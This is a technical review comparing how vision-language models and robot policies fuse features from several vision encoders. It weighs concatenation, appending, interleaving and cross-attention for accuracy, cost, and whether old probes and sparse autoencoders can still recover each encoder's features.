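With three encoders, only the first one's tokens stay free of information from the other two. One version of MouSi appends LayoutLMv3, DINOv2 and CLIP in that order, so its DINOv2 tokens can absorb information from LayoutLMv3 but not from CLIP.

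A designer who wants to study DINOv2 inside the language model should therefore put its tokens first, which seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Fan and colleagues trained one model with DINOv2 before CLIP and another with the order reversed. Across their nine benchmarks, the average score was 64.7 with DINOv2 first and 64.9 with CLIP first. The average was higher with CLIP last only when the other encoder was ConvNeXt (64.1, against 63.7 with CLIP first), although they concluded that CLIP generally works better in the later position. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

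## Cross-attention between encoders

Concatenation and sequence appending pass every encoder's features to the projector, but cross-attention fusion passes only one encoder's tokens, after each has attended to a second encoder's features. The number of image tokens is therefore the same as with a single encoder, and the two patch grids don't have to match. Probing is harder with this design because the features mix before the projector, and the second encoder has no coordinates or token positions of its own in the fused output.

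### One query and two patches

Let xᵢ be encoder A's vector for patch i, and uⱼ encoder B's vector for patch j. Three learned matrices turn these into a query for each of A's patches, and a key and a value for each of B's:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K uⱼ, vⱼ = W_V uⱼ

The score (qᵢ·kⱼ)/√d measures how well patch j matches query i, where d is the number of coordinates in a query. A softmax converts the scores for each query into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The output is

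yᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

or, for all patches at once, y = x + softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Adding xᵢ back in this way is known as a residual connection. There is one output per query, so if A has 576 patches and B has 196, the result is 576 tokens.

Suppose A's vector for a patch is x = (2, 1) and the query is just its second coordinate, so q = 1 and d = 1. Encoder B has two patches, with keys 1.1 and 0 and values (4, 0) and (0, 8). The scores are 1.1 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The model therefore adds

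0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 8) = (3, 2)

and the output is (5, 3). If A's vector were (2, −1) instead, the weights would swap, the added term would be (1, 6) and the output would be (3, 5). B's features are the same in both cases, but they contribute something different because A's features changed.

### How the added term affects probes

Call the added term c. An old probe for encoder A, applied to y, gives

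w·y + b = (w·x + b) + w·c

In the example, a probe that reads A's first coordinate should return 2 for both vectors, but it returns 5 and 3. Adjusting b can't correct both scores, because one is off by 3 and the other by 1. As with fine-tuning, a change at right angles to w would leave the score unchanged, but the architecture doesn't restrict c to those directions.

A wider language model wouldn't help recover encoder A's original features. OpenVLA's projector receives 2,176 numbers per patch, with the two encoders' features kept separate. With CLIP as encoder A, a projector placed after cross-attention receives 1,024 numbers per patch, each the sum of a CLIP feature x and a cross-attention output c, and in general x can't be computed from x + c alone.

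B's features reach the output only as an average over patches, which linear probes tolerate fairly well. If a vector r satisfies W_Vᵀr = w, where w is now an old probe for encoder B, then

r·c = Σⱼ aⱼ (w·uⱼ)

This is the weighted average of the probe's original scores, before adding b. But if B's two patches are 1 metre and 5 metres from the camera, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a depth of 2 metres, which is wrong for both. Averaging is a bigger problem for a sparse autoencoder, because an average of sparse codes usually isn't sparse. The average of eight patches with eight different active atoms each would need up to 64 atoms, and a TopK SAE keeps only k.

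The fusion isn't additive either. To run the four-way test from the discussion of projectors, take the two versions of x above and replace B's values with zeros for the comparison. The result is

I = (5, 3) − (3, 5) − (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (2, −4)

If the attention weights were fixed, the interaction term I would be zero. The interaction comes from the softmax, and it makes masking asymmetric. Masking encoder B can remove c and leave x intact, but masking encoder A also changes the queries, and therefore what the model takes from B.

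### Restricting attention to local windows

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-Gemini*, use cross-attention to add fine detail to CLIP's features. CLIP receives a 336-pixel image and produces 576 patch vectors. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, receives a 768-pixel version and produces a much finer grid of 192 by 192, or 36,864 vectors. Each CLIP patch queries only the 64 ConvNeXt vectors that cover the same part of the image, and an MLP then projects the sum:

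token = MLP(x + c)

The language model still receives 576 tokens. The windows keep ConvNeXt's information roughly in place, but each token gets only the average of 64 ConvNeXt vectors, so small details within a patch can disappear. Shi and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed windows with deformable attention, where the model learns which positions to sample. That makes it harder to say which part of the image a token's ConvNeXt information came from.

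With ConvNeXt added, accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, was 61.5%, compared with 58.2% for a LLaVA-1.5 model trained on the same data. With a smaller ConvNeXt, accuracy was only 58.4%, and the score on MME, a broader test, was 1,451.7, below the baseline's 1,510.7. The baseline never received the 768-pixel image, so the gain could come from the higher resolution rather than from cross-attention.

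Li and colleagues kept both encoders frozen, so existing probes for CLIP or ConvNeXt should still work on each encoder's own outputs if the layers match. After fusion, both the added term and the MLP's nonlinearity have changed the features that a CLIP probe would take as input.

### A gate and a mixture of layers

Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CoME-VL*, combine SigLIP 2 with DINOv3. SigLIP 2's 24 by 24 grid supplies the queries, DINOv3's 14 by 14 grid supplies the keys and values, and a gate controls the size of the added term:

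V_fused = V_SigLIP + tanh(γ) · CrossAttn(V_SigLIP, V_DINO)

The learned gate γ starts at zero, so the model initially uses only SigLIP 2's features and gradually adds DINOv3's. The trained value of γ is a poor measure of DINOv3's influence, because large values in W_V can compensate for a small γ. For a given probe, a better measure is how much w·c varies across patches compared with w·x, with the gate included in c.

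Because the grids don't match, the model also uses RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The match scores then depend on how far apart two patches are. The values aren't rotated, so RoPE affects which DINOv3 patches contribute without adding their positions to the result.

The residual connection might suggest that an old SigLIP 2 probe needs to cope only with DINOv3's term. But V_SigLIP isn't the output of any one layer. It is

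V_SigLIP = Σₗ sₗ Qₗ LN(Zₗ)

where Zₗ are the features at layer l, LN normalises them, Qₗ is an orthogonal matrix and the learned weights sₗ sum to 1. The sum runs over all 27 layers. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix is easy to undo if the width doesn't shrink, but adding 27 such products isn't. A probe for layer 26 therefore picks up terms from 26 other layers, even before the model adds anything from DINOv3. Training also updated SigLIP 2's weights.

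Deria and colleagues froze DINOv3, so old probes can still be used on its own output. In the fused tokens, however, its features appear only as a mixture of 14 layers, averaged over patches. Unlike the other encoder, whose weights changed, DINOv3 has no residual connection.

The paper's main ablation varies which layers enter the mixture. Molmo, the VLM that CoME-VL builds on, uses one encoder. Pointing counts as correct within 5 pixels of the target, and the last column gives inference time:

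| SigLIP 2 layers | DINOv3 layers | Charts (%) | Counting (%) | Pointing (%) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | none | 52.39 | 83.31 | 68.94 | 1.26 |
| 22–27 | 0–9 | 54.96 | 84.23 | 67.65 | 1.33 |
| 0–22 | 0–9 | 56.17 | 86.97 | 74.59 | 1.37 |
| 22–27 | 10–23 | 56.06 | 87.21 | 74.87 | 1.34 |
| 0–22 | 10–23 | 56.91 | 87.67 | 75.13 | 1.40 |
| 0–27 | 10–23 | 57.24 | 87.83 | 75.94 | 1.52 |

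For pointing, SigLIP 2's earlier layers and DINOv3's later ones seem largely interchangeable. Switching the worst fused version to either set raises its accuracy from 67.65% to about 75%, and switching it to both adds very little. A location probe retrained on the fused tokens could therefore be relying on either encoder.

It is less clear how much DINOv3 or cross-attention contributed to the improvement over Molmo, because no version in this comparison mixes SigLIP 2's layers without adding DINOv3. In a separate test, Deria and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with older encoders. Counting accuracy was 85.91% with the original DINO, 86.12% with DINOv2 and 87.83% with DINOv3, so the choice of second encoder matters somewhat.

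### Learned queries in Cambrian-1

The "spatial vision aggregator" in *Cambrian-1* (2024) doesn't take its queries from one encoder's patches. It copies a single learned vector to every position in a 24 by 24 grid and uses the 576 copies as queries. Each query covers the same small region in four encoders. CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 supply one vector each, and ConvNeXt supplies 16 because its grid is finer. Each encoder has its own key and value matrices, but one softmax covers all 19 vectors:

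y = Σₑ Σⱼ aₑⱼ W_V,ₑ uₑⱼ

where e stands for the encoder. This resembles BRAVE's use of learned queries, except that each of BRAVE's queries can draw on the whole image.

No encoder has a residual connection here, so no slice of the output carries one encoder's features unchanged. The value matrices could learn to send each encoder's features to different coordinates, but the architecture doesn't reserve coordinates for any encoder. The 19 vectors also can't in general be recovered from one vector of the same width.

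The encoders share a softmax, so if ConvNeXt's keys match a query better, the weights on DINOv2's features fall, even though those features haven't changed. The model also joins a summary of the whole image to each query, so the weights in one corner of the image can depend on objects in another.

Cambrian-1 applies the aggregator three times before the language model, then adds more cross-attention layers inside the language model. The 8-billion-parameter version has one after every third language-model layer, the 13-billion version after every fourth and the 34-billion version after every ninth. Image tokens at layer 10 therefore contain visual information that entered at several depths. To mask DINOv2, a researcher has to mask it at every entry point, because if it were masked only at the language model's input, its features would re-enter a few layers later.

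In an experiment with CLIP and ConvNeXt, this repetition raised the average score on text and chart benchmarks from 52.4 to 53.3. The successor model in *Cambrian-S* (2025) drops the aggregator and uses only SigLIP 2 with a two-layer MLP, to balance performance and efficiency.

### Where robot policies add the second encoder

Several robot policies use cross-attention to add features from VGGT, a network that reconstructs 3D scenes from ordinary images. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GR00T-N1.5, a policy from NVIDIA. They added VGGT's features either before or after the language model, with a gate that starts near zero. The gate was crucial for fusion before the language model because the rest of the policy had been trained without VGGT.

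*3D-MIX for VLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar fusion before the language model without this gate. The policy succeeded on 4.7% of simulated tasks in one benchmark, compared with 57.8% for the same policy without VGGT. The two studies used different models and training, so the missing gate may not be the whole explanation. The 3D-MIX version also normalises the result, LN(x + c). Normalisation divides by the spread of the summed vector, so VGGT can change the scale of an old probe's score even when w·c is zero.

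Fusing VGGT features after the language model doesn't affect probes inside the language model in the version that Yang and colleagues tested, because they trained only the fusion module and the part of the policy that generates actions. *ExStereo* (2026) also leaves the VLM unchanged. Its action tokens query 256 tokens from a stereo encoder, so a probe fitted on any layer of the original VLM gives the same scores after fusion.

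Depth information can survive cross-attention, at least when training encourages it. Yang and colleagues trained new depth probes on the NYU indoor dataset. The average error was 0.73 metres at the output of GR00T's VLM and 0.41 metres on VGGT's own features. When they added VGGT before the language model, the error at the VLM's output was 0.44 metres, even though the language model was frozen. But they trained the fusion module together with each probe, so the module could learn to supply depth in whatever form the probe could use. The result doesn't show that a fusion module trained to control a robot would do the same, or that a probe already trained on VGGT's features would still work.

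### Attention weights and the added term

The encoders' outputs before fusion are the easiest place to use an old probe, under the same conditions as OpenVLA's slices. Cross-attention also produces weights that a researcher can inspect. For the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1, *Cambrian-1* reports how attention is divided among the encoders on three datasets:

| Images | ConvNeXt | SigLIP | DINOv2 | CLIP |
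|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (GQA) | 27.7% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 44.5% | 31.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Science diagrams (ScienceQA) | 30.9% | 35.2% | 17.6% | 16.3% |

ConvNeXt's share rises on documents, where fine detail matters. But ConvNeXt supplies 16 of the 19 vectors for each query, so equal attention to every vector would give it 84% of the total weight. If these percentages add up the weights of all 16 vectors, even 44.5% is below that level.

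Attention weights show where the model took information from, but not which concept it used. The keys determine which patches match a query, and the values determine what the model copies from them. A query could match a patch because it contains writing and then copy only its colour. If W_V maps depth to zero, the model copies no depth information, however large the attention weight. A large share of attention doesn't show that an encoder is useful either. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* that masking SigLIP in this model improved accuracy on vision-centric benchmarks by 16%.

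If a researcher masks an encoder by replacing its features with zeros, its keys and scores become zero, but the softmax still gives those scores positive weights. The masked encoder contributes nothing but still takes attention away from the others. To remove it completely, the researcher has to exclude its vectors from the softmax.

The added term, c, is more informative than the weights. In a design with a residual connection, a researcher can save c while the model runs and subtract it from y to recover x, up to rounding error. An old probe for encoder B can be converted and applied to c alone, where it returns the weighted average described above. If the attention has several heads, each with its own weights and value matrix, the researcher has to convert and apply the probe separately for each head.

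Cambrian-1's aggregator has no x to recover, but the output of a single attention layer can still be split into one term per encoder. DINOv2's term is the sum of its values multiplied by their weights. Those weights add up to DINOv2's share of the attention, S, instead of 1, so a converted probe r has to correct for it:

score = (r·c_DINO)/S + b

Since DINOv2 supplies only one vector per query, this gives the old probe's score for that patch if W_V preserves the direction the probe uses. The split applies to one image at a time, because giving SigLIP a different image would change S, and therefore the size of DINOv2's term, even if DINOv2 received the same image as before.

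## Accuracy and cost of the fusion designs compared

Two studies have compared fusion designs in otherwise similar VLMs: *Eagle*, by Shi and colleagues, and *Rethinking the Mixture of Vision Encoders Paradigm for Enhanced Visual Understanding*, a revised version of the LEO paper by Nasr Azadani, Riddell and colleagues (2025). Cross-attention, which also makes the encoders' features hardest to separate, did worst in both. Both also found that, with two encoders, sequence appending beat channel concatenation. *Eagle* nevertheless recommends channel concatenation, while the LEO paper recommends interleaving, which *Eagle* didn't test.

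### CLIP and ConvNeXt in Eagle

Shi and colleagues built their models on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned each one on the same 1.8 million examples. They trained the encoders as well. The last column averages 11 benchmarks, each rescaled to a maximum of 1,000, and DocVQA tests reading scanned documents:

| Design | Image tokens | Tokens per second | DocVQA (%) | Average |
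|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 1,024 | not given | 65.0 | 670.5 |
| ConvNeXt alone | 1,024 | not given | 77.9 | 682.1 |
| Appending | 2,048 | 46.1 | 77.7 | 690.5 |
| Channel concatenation | 1,024 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 681.5 |
| Cross-attention, as in Mini-Gemini | 1,024 | 45.3 | 68.3 | 672.5 |
| Deformable attention | 1,024 | 47.3 | 69.5 | 674.3 |

Appending and concatenation kept ConvNeXt's ability to read documents. Mini-Gemini's cross-attention closed only about a quarter of the gap between CLIP and ConvNeXt, and its average score was barely above CLIP's alone. This makes sense, because ConvNeXt's features reach the language model only as weighted averages added to CLIP's features.

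Appending's 9-point lead over concatenation may overstate its advantage, because about two thirds of the lead comes from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Appending scored 54.5% on VizWiz and concatenation scored 48.0%. The other six fused models in the comparison all scored between 53.6% and 57.3%, so concatenation's score looks like an unlucky result. About 28% of VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, and a model's score may depend heavily on how readily it labels questions unanswerable. Without VizWiz, appending leads by only about 3 points.

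When Shi and colleagues added SAM as a third encoder, concatenation's score rose to 690.4 and appending's fell to 686.2. But most of concatenation's improvement came from its VizWiz score returning to a normal 55.9%, so this is weak evidence that concatenation works better with more encoders. The difference in speed is clearer, since appending generated text 13% more slowly than concatenation with three encoders. Shi and colleagues describe the two designs' performance as comparable, and they prefer concatenation partly because its sequences are shorter.

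### OpenVLA's pair in LEO

Nasr Azadani and colleagues compared all four designs with six pairs of encoders, including SigLIP and DINOv2. They cut each image into tiles and used InternLM2, another 7-billion-parameter language model. The scores are percentages averaged over eight benchmarks. InternViT is the vision encoder from the InternVL family of VLMs.

| Encoders | Interleaving | Appending | Channel concatenation | Cross-attention |
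|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP + SAM | 64.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt | 64.0 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| InternViT + DINOv2 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| InternViT + SAM | 64.9 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| InternViT + ConvNeXt | 63.7 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 62.5 |

With SigLIP and DINOv2, interleaving beat concatenation by an average of 2.5 points. More than half of that gap comes from two benchmarks, ScienceQA (6.1 points) and TextVQA (4.9 points). On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in photographs, the two designs scored within 0.1 points of each other.

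Interleaving and appending use 512 tokens per tile, while concatenation and cross-attention use 256. For an image with six tiles plus a small copy of the whole picture, the language model receives 3,584 image tokens with the first two designs and 1,792 with the other two. The interleaved model's advantage over concatenation could therefore come from the extra tokens. Interleaving also beat appending, which uses the same number of tokens, by 1.6 points for SigLIP and DINOv2 and by 0.8 points on average over the six pairs.

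According to the paper's appendix, all four designs used a shared projector. Such a projector should be smaller in the appended and interleaved models, where it takes one encoder's vector at a time, than in the concatenated model, where it takes both together. But the appended and interleaved models have 679 million parameters outside the language model and the concatenated one has 670 million, so the projectors may not have been fully matched.

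### Separate projectors

In another experiment, Nasr Azadani and colleagues kept the tokens interleaved and gave each encoder its own projector. They paired InternViT with five other encoders, and the average score rose by 1.9 points, a relative gain of 2.9%. The gain was 2.6 points with SAM but only 0.3 with DINOv2. With DINOv2, scores rose on six of the eight benchmarks, but a 2.5-point drop on ScienceQA cancelled half of their combined gain. They did not test SigLIP with DINOv2.

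Part of the benefit of separate projectors may come from better initial weights. LEO initialises a projector from existing weights if its encoder was already trained with language, and randomly otherwise. Separate projectors also caused no delay, with each answer taking 3.19 seconds, against 3.25 with a shared projector.

### How much could be chance

Neither study reports repeated training runs. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) gives some idea of the noise. It trained 7-billion-parameter VLMs three times from different random starting weights, and the standard deviations were between 0.1 and 1.1 points. All three runs used the training data in the same order, so the full variation is probably larger.

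Taking the upper figure of 1.1 points for every benchmark, the difference between two eight-benchmark averages would have a standard deviation of

√2 × 1.1 / √8 ≈ 0.55 points

if the benchmarks varied independently. If they all rose and fell together, it would be √2 × 1.1, or about 1.6 points. Interleaving's lead of 1.6 points over appending for OpenVLA's pair is therefore somewhere between one and three standard deviations.

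The consistency across pairs is more convincing than any single gap. Concatenation beat cross-attention in all six pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the designs were equally good and the runs independent. Interleaving beat appending in five pairs and tied in the sixth. However, the pairs share encoders and training data, so they are not fully independent tests.

### Frozen encoders and other differences

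The studies' results differ most on whether to train the encoders. In *Eagle*, training them raised the score of the concatenated CLIP and ConvNeXt model from 652.0 to 681.5, a much larger change than switching between concatenation and appending made. In *LEO*, which used InternViT and SAM, training them lowered the average score from 67.5 to 65.6, and scores fell on all eight benchmarks.

Nasr Azadani and colleagues suspect that tiling explains the difference, and some of Eagle's results support this. When Shi and colleagues used CLIP alone at its original resolution of 336 pixels, training it lowered the average score from 616.5 to 562.6. At 448 pixels, training raised the score from 589.7 to 670.5. Training may mainly help an encoder adapt to an image size it wasn't built for. Tiling reduces that need by showing the encoder a large image in pieces. This is encouraging for probes because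 it suggests that a model can process detailed images accurately without changes to its encoders' weights.

The results also depend on the choice of encoders. Shi and colleagues used channel concatenation in every fused model that included DINOv2, and adding DINOv2 to their best set of five encoders lowered the average score from 697.1 to 686.8. In LEO, the pairs with DINOv2 had the highest scores under interleaving but not under cross-attention. So a ranking of fusion designs based on CLIP and ConvNeXt may not apply to OpenVLA's pair.

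The benchmarks also differ, since *Eagle* includes three tests of reading documents, charts and text that are missing from LEO's eight. Neither comparison tests locating described objects, where DINOv2 helped most in Prismatic, so we don't know which design makes the best use of DINOv2's spatial information. Localisation can also depend heavily on details other than the layout. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), which fuses DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP, finds that direct fusion can hurt localisation and that a "stabilized" version improves it substantially.

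### What the extra tokens cost

Nasr Azadani and colleagues fused InternViT and SAM and measured 42.5 tokens per second with concatenation, 41.1 with appending, 40.3 with interleaving and 38.7 with cross-attention. Interleaving doubles the number of image tokens but was only 5% slower than concatenation. The language model processes image tokens once, before it starts to answer, so the extra tokens probably add little to the time a long answer takes.

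OpenVLA, a robot policy, generates only seven tokens for each camera image, so processing the image takes up a larger share of its time than in a model that writes long answers. Speeds measured on long answers therefore probably understate how much appending or interleaving would slow a robot policy.

Deria and colleagues argue that cross-attention saves time. CoME-VL takes 1.52 seconds per sample, and they report about 2.2 seconds for COMM, an earlier model that combines CLIP and DINOv2 features directly. But these are different models, so we can't attribute the gap to fusion alone. In LEO's more closely matched test, cross-attention was the slowest design, though it used half as many image tokens as interleaving.

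### Does feature alignment decide the winner?

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy*, propose as a general rule that concatenation should do better when pretraining has already aligned the two sets of features, as CLIP's does for images and text, and cross-attention when it hasn't.

They tested the rule by fusing image features with caption features, not features from two vision encoders. Networks with under a million parameters predicted whether a caption from Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 photographs, belonged to an image. Each image and each caption was a single vector of 512 numbers. With CLIP features and 16,384 image–caption pairs, concatenation was 93.3% accurate and cross-attention 89.2%, averaged over three runs.

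The evidence for the rule is weak. Zhou and Xie write that cross-attention beats concatenation when the features are unaligned, but they give no scores for that experiment. When they weakened the alignment by adding noise to CLIP's features, concatenation's lead first grew from 1.3 to 2.8 points, although under the rule it should have shrunk, and then the two methods tied.

The attention formula is a bigger problem. The caption supplies the query and the image supplies a single key, so the softmax always gives that key a weight of 1. As written, the output would be the same for every caption, and the network could do no better than guessing. The code presumably contains something that the formula leaves out. Even so, with a single key the network could not weight some image patches more than others, which is the main purpose of cross-attention in a VLM.

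LEO's results don't fit the rule either. Cross-attention came last, although it should suit DINOv2 and SigLIP because they were never trained to match each other. Lack of data doesn't seem to be the reason. When Nasr Azadani and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1 million to 1.8 million examples, two of their cross-attention models improved by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

### Comparisons on robot tasks

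There doesn't seem to be a controlled comparison of all four designs for DINOv2 and SigLIP in a robot policy. *DynaFLIP* (2026) pairs DINOv2 with three encoders on LIBERO but always concatenates their features. Yang and colleagues compared two places to add VGGT's features to a policy and used cross-attention in both.

The closest experiments combine other kinds of input, and they disagree:

- *GeoHAT* (2026) adds 3D position data to the colour images of a mobile robot. Joining the two sets of features succeeded 72.1% of the time, adding them together 66.4%, and joint attention 65.9%. The joined version doubles the number of tokens, so it corresponds to sequence appending.
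- *Learning Action Manifold with Multi-view Latent Priors for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the opposite order, with cross-attention ahead of simple concatenation.
- *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) combines camera views. Cross-attention succeeded about 60% of the time on object positions seen in training, compared with 39% for putting the views' tokens in one sequence. On new positions, both succeeded 31.0% of the time over 900 attempts.

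The last result suggests that training performance is a poor basis for choosing a fusion design. However, neither policy in that test had a token to mark the goal, which kept success rates low and may have hidden a real difference between them.

### The designs side by side

The table assumes a causal language model and two encoders with n patches each. Eagle's scores (out of 1,000) are for CLIP and ConvNeXt. LEO's scores (out of 100) are for SigLIP and DINOv2.

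| Design | Image tokens | Eagle | LEO | Where each encoder is traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel concatenation | n | 681.5 | 63.9 | In its own slice, up to the projector |
| Sequence appending | 2n | 690.5 | 64.8 | In its own tokens at the language model's input; in later layers, only the encoder placed first, and only with a single image or tile |
| Sequence interleaving | 2n | not tested | 66.4 | In its own tokens at the language model's input |
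| Cross-attention | n | 672.5 | 62.5 | Only in its own output before fusion |

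## Evidence from trained models on separability after fusion

Nobody seems to have measured directly how much of one encoder's output can be recovered after the projector in a model with two vision encoders. The closest experiments mask encoders in fused VLMs, measure what projectors preserve in single-encoder VLMs, or train probes and SAEs inside robot policies, including OpenVLA.

### Masking one encoder at a time

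In their study of encoder redundancy, Wang and colleagues took eight fused VLMs and replaced the output of one or more encoders with zeros. They tested the models on 15 benchmarks in four categories: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as MMVP. They define an encoder's conditional utilization rate as the fraction of its accuracy that the model loses without that encoder:

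(accuracy with all encoders − accuracy without this one) / accuracy with all encoders

The information gap is the highest rate among a model's encoders minus the lowest.

Cambrian-1 8B, for example, scores 56.65% on vision-centric tasks with all four encoders and 65.80% without SigLIP. SigLIP's utilization rate is therefore

(56.65 − 65.80) / 56.65 = −16%

The rate is negative because the model does better without SigLIP. CLIP has the highest rate on these tasks, 5.6%, so the information gap is about 22%. The overall gap is the difference between the highest and lowest encoder averages over the four categories.

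| Model | Fusion | Encoders | Gap on text and charts | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-X4 8B Plus | Channel concatenation | 4 | 92.89% | 70.27% |
| I-MoF 13B | Interleaving | 2 | 80.92% | 40.63% |
| Cambrian-1 8B | Learned queries | 4 | 73.07% | 26.24% |
| Eagle-X5 7B | Channel concatenation | 5 | 30.17% | 11.48% |
| Eagle2 9B | Channel concatenation | 2 | 28.03% | 2.24% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | Channel concatenation | 2 | 0.51% | 1.15% |

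I-MoF is the version of LLaVA-1.5 that Tong and colleagues released with interleaved CLIP and DINOv2 features. Its gap is much larger than those of Eagle2 and DeepSeek-VL, but Eagle-X4 8B Plus, which uses channel concatenation, has the largest gap of all. The gaps therefore don't show that interleaving makes a model depend on one encoder. The models also have different encoders, language models and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of fusion.

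The overall gap can also mislead in other ways. I-MoF scores only 4.3% on text and charts with both encoders, so its 80.92% gap there is just 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Without that category, its overall gap would be about 27%. I-MoF still relies heavily on CLIP. Its accuracy on general questions falls from 47.9% to 22.4% without CLIP, but only to 47.1% without DINOv2.

Eagle2's overall gap is small because its encoders have opposite strengths. One has a utilization rate of 32% on text and charts and close to zero on general and vision-centric tasks, while the other has rates of 4% and about 10%, respectively. Wang and colleagues list the encoders as SAM and SigLIP in one table and as SigLIP and ConvNeXt in another, so it isn't clear which one has the higher rate on text and charts.

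DeepSeek-VL depends on both of its encoders for text and charts. It scores 54.0% on these tasks, and masking either SAM or SigLIP cuts that to about 28%. Its information gap is small because it depends on the two about equally, so a small gap doesn't show that either encoder is redundant.

### Zeros and averages

In Wang and colleagues' study, EVA-02, a 304-million-parameter encoder in Eagle-X4 8B Plus, has the highest utilization rate, at 92.89% on text and chart tasks. Masking it reduces accuracy on those tasks from 71.9% to 5.2%.

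Some of that damage probably comes from the zeros used for masking. The model scores 11.0% on general questions with only EVA-02 masked, but 25.6% with all four encoders masked. Three working encoders shouldn't give a lower score than none, unless the later layers process normal features poorly when they appear beside a block of zeros.

It is easy to see how this could happen with channel concatenation. Let v be the masked encoder's vector, v̄ its average over many images, and W the block of the projector's first layer that multiplies v. In training, that layer always received

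Wv = Wv̄ + W(v − v̄)

The first term is the same for every image, and the layer's other weights adapted to it. Replacing v with zeros removes both terms and moves the inputs to the nonlinear units away from their usual range. Replacing v with v̄ removes only the second term, which varies between images.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Eagle-X4 8B Plus. The last two columns give its accuracy when only EVA-02 is left unmasked:

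| Benchmark | All encoders | Others set to zero | Others set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 66.29% | 10.67% | 65.96% |
| ScienceQA | 80.16% | 72.06% | 79.97% |
| MMBench | 71.39% | 62.29% | 69.76% |
| MMVP | 71.00% | 66.00% | 69.00% |

When masked features are replaced with zeros, ConvNeXt seems essential for reading text, because keeping it alongside EVA-02 restores TextVQA accuracy to 65.91%. But the model reads almost as well without ConvNeXt if averages are used instead. Wang and colleagues describe zero-masking as a more stringent version of the same test, but the 56-point loss disappears with averages, so it is mostly caused by unfamiliar input. All the gaps in the earlier table come from zero-masking, so the large ones may be much too high.

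A researcher who uses mean-masking should average over many images, because an average over the patches of the image being tested would still contain some information about that image.

### Why reliance isn't separability

A model's reliance on an encoder doesn't show whether a probe can read that encoder's features. If the projector outputs (p, q), with one number from each encoder, and the language model doesn't use q, the second encoder's utilization rate is zero, but a probe can still read q exactly. If the projector outputs only p + q and every answer depends on the sum, both encoders have high utilization rates, but a probe can't recover either number.

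DINOv2 in Cambrian-1 is close to the first case. When Wang and colleagues masked the other three encoders, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% on vision-centric tasks, compared with 35.8% when they masked all four. DINOv2 alone also added at most 3 points in any category in the 3-billion and 13-billion versions. These models can do very little with DINOv2's features alone, although probes on the same features predict depth and segmentation accurately.

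The masking scores also can't show whether a fusion is additive. DeepSeek-VL's accuracy on general questions is 69.8% with both encoders, 61.4% without SAM, 60.6% without SigLIP and 31.1% without either. The four-way difference is

69.8 − 61.4 − 60.6 + 31.1 = −21.1

which is far from zero. Each encoder can partly make up for the loss of the other. But this interaction could arise in the language model even if the projector is purely additive.

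OpenVLA isn't among the eight models, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that masks its DINOv2 or SigLIP slice.

### What a projector preserves of one encoder

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how projectors change visual features in three VLMs, treating each as having a single encoder. LLaVA's two-layer MLP keeps all 576 patches and widens each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. Idefics2 uses attention to compress 576 vectors into 64, and Qwen2.5-VL merges groups of four patches, leaving 144.

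The first test measured what fraction of an image's k nearest neighbours in the encoder's feature space were still among its k nearest neighbours after projection. The overlap was at most 61.6% for LLaVA, around 50% for Idefics2, and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Nearest neighbours can change even when every probe converts exactly, so these figures don't establish that probes fail. Take three images with features A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 1). A's nearest neighbour is C. If a projector multiplies the second coordinate by 10, C moves to (0, 10) and A's nearest neighbour becomes B, so the overlap for A at k = 1 is zero. An old probe with weights (w₁, w₂) still gives the same output once its weights are converted to (w₁, w₂/10).

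The overlap between nearest neighbours before and after projection doesn't track how useful the features are very well either. Li and colleagues used the features to search for photographs of the same bird species. For LLaVA, the success rate among the five nearest neighbours fell from 21.8% before projection to 17.2% after it. For Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%, even though only 8% of the neighbours stayed the same.

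Their other experiment is more relevant to recoverability. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch features from the projector's output, using COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. On the COCO test set, the average squared error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Because they had normalised the features, always guessing the average should give an error of about 1. LLaVA's projector therefore seems to preserve roughly 90% of the variance in a form a small nonlinear network can recover.

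The two higher errors don't prove that the information is gone. Li and colleagues used an MLP to reconstruct LLaVA's features and transformers for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, so the transformers may have been harder to train. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate information loss in the projector from failures of the reconstruction network.

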